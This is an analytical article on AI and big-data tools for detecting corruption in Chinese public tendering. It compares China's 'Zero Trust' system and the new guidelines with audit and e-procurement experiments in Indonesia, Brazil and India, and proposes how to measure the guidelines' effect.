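The payment can be just as hard to detect. Wu Yunyuan, who chaired a city investment company in Liuzhou, used his control over contracts to earn bribes but left the money with the businessmen, planning to collect it once he had safely retired. Until he collected it, his bank records would not have shown the bribes. 凤凰网 reports that he was sentenced to 15 years in prison.

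Corruption after the award leaves plenty of records, but other offices hold them, so a tool that analyses only bids would miss it. The winner of the 10-million-yuan county road contract could bid low and then ask for more money to deal with unexpected rock. A 9 per cent increase would bring in 900,000 yuan and stay below the 10 per cent at which the tenderer must review the whole performance of the contract. The contractor could also bill for gravel it never laid.

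Payment data can help detect corruption. An essay by Lü Jingsheng, translated by David Cowhig in *2026: AI Enlisted in PRC Efforts at Anti-Corruption* (2026), describes a case in Guilin, in southern China. A model that monitors abnormal flows of money helped investigators trace unusual transactions between a former deputy bureau director and a contractor while construction payments were being settled. To find such cases routinely, a city would need to connect its tender files to change orders, site records and payments, and inspect the construction in person.

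### Who chooses what the system looks for

Cowhig writes in a note above the translation that the practical effect of these systems depends on who controls the data and sets the criteria for abnormal behaviour. This matters in tendering because several of the officials convicted in Hunan had run supervisory bodies.

An official can weaken a system without switching it off by leaving one state-owned company's contracts out of the data, setting the limit for abnormal prices so high that nothing crosses it, or having alerts sent to a loyal deputy. Rank also matters because discipline commissions divide cases by seniority. A county commission that finds evidence against its own county's Party secretary has to pass the case to a higher-level commission.

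The authorities reply that technology must stay within the law, as the CCDI stressed in January, and that people make the final decisions. They can also point to cases described by 凤凰网, in which investigators using AI, big data or blockchain tools caught officials ranging from junior clerks to Yao Qian, a former department director at the securities regulator, who took 2,000 units of the cryptocurrency ether.

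Yao's case, which investigators have passed to prosecutors, shows that technology can help build a case against powerful people once somebody decides to investigate them. It does not show whether an alert about a protected official would lead to an investigation. Human control protects innocent people from the tools' mistakes, but it also lets someone ignore a correct alert. The best safeguard would be to send a copy of every serious alert, with the reason for closing it, to a higher level of government that local leaders cannot influence.

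### What is known about "Zero Trust"

Critics often cite an earlier AI system, Zero Trust, as proof that officials will not tolerate such scrutiny. Stephen Chen's *Is China's corruption-busting AI system 'Zero Trust' being turned off*, published in 2019 in the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported that the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Party's internal control bodies had developed the system, which could search more than 150 protected government databases. The system mapped officials' relationships and looked for suspicious property transfers, building contracts, land deals and demolitions. It covered only 30 counties and cities, mostly poor and remote. It had caught 8,721 officials since 2012, most of whom kept their jobs after a warning or minor punishment.

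The report said that Mayang county, Li county and the city of Huaihua, all in Hunan, had stopped using it. Its sources for this were unnamed researchers, one of whom guessed that the local governments "may not feel quite comfortable with the new technology". None of the local authorities answered the newspaper's questions.

Zhang Yi, an official at the discipline commission in Ningxiang, also in Hunan, spoke under his own name. He said his agency was among the few still using the system and was under "enormous pressure". He said the system was meant to save officials at an early stage of corruption, that his staff verified its results, and that humans always made the final decision. An unnamed official in Jiangxi said nobody handed over data willingly, though most did "with a bit of pressure".

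The system's existence and its use in Ningxiang are fairly well established. The shutdowns are less well established, and the motive for them is a guess. The headline suggested that the system was too efficient, but Chen also gives more ordinary possible reasons for the shutdowns. Officials questioned whether any law allowed a computer to search sensitive databases, and the researchers admitted that the system explained its conclusions badly.

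The 8,721 people caught using the system were only about 0.6 per cent of the more than 1.4 million people China disciplined in roughly the same years, while the system covered about 1 per cent of the country's area. These places had relatively few people, which may explain the gap. Nobody has published a comparison with similar counties that did not have the system, and some of the 8,721 might have been caught without it.

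Other data systems of that period operated openly. China Daily's *Big data technology helps China's Guizhou fight corruption* (2018) describes several, and reports that a town Party chief had to repay 6,900 yuan in fuel costs after using an official car privately for 23 days. Local officials may have found it easier to accept a system that detected this kind of misuse than one that mapped their families' property.

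The tools in the February guidelines have stronger backing, from eight national agencies, and tender files are less sensitive than family bank accounts. Both should make a quiet shutdown less likely. Resistance may return when provinces try to connect the tools to payments and personal records, although those connections would make the tools most useful against bribery.

### Audits in Indonesia and Brazil

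Field studies from other countries can at least show whether people steal less when they expect a check. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, ran an experiment in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build gravel roads. Before work began, 283 villages in randomly chosen subdistricts learned that government auditors would definitely examine their project, up from the normal chance of about 4 per cent.

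When the roads were finished, engineers dug into them to measure how much rock, sand and gravel they contained. They also asked suppliers about prices and villagers about wages. The missing money was the difference between their cost estimate and the village's accounts. It averaged 27.7 per cent in the villages without the extra audits and 19.2 per cent in those with them, a fall of almost a third. The statistical evidence is moderate, because chance alone would produce a gap that large about 6 times in 100 if the audits had no effect.

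It made no significant difference whether auditors came during construction or only afterwards, so the threat of an audit probably caused most of the effect. Nearly a fifth of the money still disappeared in villages that were certain to be audited. Auditors found problems in 90 per cent of those villages, but most were procedural, such as missing receipts or tenders that broke the rules, and few could have led to a conviction.

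The results are partly encouraging for AI tools, which also check paperwork. Villages with better administrative scores from the auditors had less money missing, so procedural faults were a useful sign of theft even though they did not prove it. But the villages reported prices accurately and hid the losses in the quantities, so software that compared prices with the market would have found nothing. Officials facing an audit also gave more project jobs to their relatives, which the auditors did not check.

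Olken also tried inviting more villagers to the meetings where officials explained their spending, and found little effect on average. In *Monitoring Corruption*, Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020) reanalysed the experiment and found that the invitations had a large effect in villages without an audit but none in villages with one. Villagers may have left the monitoring to the auditors. Chinese bidders could likewise stop complaining if they assume that software has checked everything, so trading centres should track whether complaints fall.

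Larger-scale evidence comes from Brazil. From 2003, the federal comptroller chose municipalities by public lottery and sent 10 to 15 auditors to each for a week or two. It published their reports and sent them to prosecutors and the police. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2016) compared municipalities being audited for the first time with others that had been audited before. Because the lottery determined which municipalities were in each group, the two groups should otherwise have been alike.

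Corruption was about 8 per cent lower in municipalities that had been audited before, and legal action against corruption was 20 per cent more likely. The researchers tested whether mayors had only learned to hide corruption, and found no support for this. Using a model, they estimate that 72 per cent of the reduction came from fear of legal and other consequences outside elections. An audit in a neighbouring municipality also reduced corruption by 7.5 per cent in places with local media.

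Avis and colleagues describe a related experiment that is more relevant to tendering. In May 2009, the comptroller told 120 municipalities that it would audit 30 of them a year later. This raised their risk of an audit by about 20 percentage points, and the share of local purchases involving waste or corruption fell by about 20 per cent.

### Electronic tendering in India and Indonesia

Audits rely on people, so their results are weak evidence about software. In *Can Electronic Procurement Improve Infrastructure Provision?*, Lewis-Faupel, Neggers and colleagues (2016) studied what happened when Indian states and Indonesian provinces moved tenders for public works online. Because the regions switched at different times, the researchers could compare the change in each region that switched with the change over the same period in regions still using paper. They had data on more than 20,000 contracts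 in India and 14,000 tenders in Indonesia.

Prices did not clearly fall in either country. But independent inspectors in India graded the roads about 12 per cent higher, and in Indonesia the share of construction projects finished on time rose from 5 to 20 per cent. Companies from outside the region won contracts more often. Much of the improvement seems to have come from better contractors entering and winning, rather than from existing contractors working harder.

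Corruption had probably helped keep them out. In 95 per cent of a sample of 188 paper tenders from the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh, officials evaluated only one company's price, because no other company had bid or the officials had disqualified the rest. The online systems hid contractors' names from officials until the technical review was complete.

### What might carry over to China

China has already moved much of its tendering online, so it cannot get those gains again. AI adds the ability to check conditions and search for patterns. If it removes tailored conditions, it should have the same result, with more companies from elsewhere bidding and winning. Chen Zeyun writes that companies' trust in Guangzhou's market is growing, but gives no figures for new entrants, which the trading group could easily count.

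The Indonesian and Brazilian audits make it plausible that officials steal less when they expect a check. Deterrence could be stronger in China, where discipline commissions can threaten penalties far heavier than having an audit report read out at a village meeting. But both audit programmes sent people to inspect the works on site. A Chinese official who learns that software will check his tender file faces a weaker threat, at least until an inspector follows up.

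The larger difference is that Brazil's audits were more independent. The comptroller chose its targets by lottery and published its findings, so mayors could not arrange to be left out and voters could read the reports. China's systems belong to the governments and Party bodies whose officials they examine, and those bodies publish little beyond totals. I therefore would not expect the percentages from other countries to hold in China, even if the effect is in the same direction.

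One Chinese result is consistent with this. Wang told 凤凰网 that a student of his had studied the Yangtze delta, where some places put all public trading under a single supervisor. The reform reduced the number of officials committing job-related crimes by about 4 a year for every 10,000 public employees, with a larger effect where corruption had been worse. However, the reform was administrative, and crime figures normally count only officials who are caught.

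### Measuring the effect of the guidelines

Better measures of corruption than case counts or prices would be the amount of gravel in a road, the cost of changes after the award, or the share of contracts won by newcomers. Case counts can't be used because a good detection tool should raise them at first, even while corruption falls. Prices are not much more reliable, since the rigged concrete contracts of 2024 came in a third below the price ceiling.

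The timetable offers a comparison like the one in India and Indonesia, because the guidelines start with selected provinces and cities, as Zhu reports, and spread more widely in 2027. Engineers could inspect a random sample of finished roads in both groups. With invented results for the share of roads with much less material than the contractor billed for:

| | Before the tools | After | Change |
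|---|---|---|---|
| Cities that start in 2026 | 20% | 13% | −7 points |
| Cities that start later | 18% | 16% | −2 points |

The later cities improved by 2 points without the tools, so the estimated effect is the remaining 5. Subtracting the later cities' improvement corrects for anything that affects both groups equally, such as the national credit measures that take effect in January 2027. Local campaigns could still distort the estimate. For example, Anhui began a drive against bid-rigging in August 2026, which could explain an improvement in Hefei. The early cities also volunteered, so they may be better run than the rest.

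A lottery would solve both problems. A province that cannot equip every county at once could draw lots to decide which start first, as Brazil did for its audits. It could also guarantee a randomly chosen half of those counties an investigator to follow up every serious alert. Comparing the two halves would show how much of the effect comes from the software and how much from the people who act on its alerts.
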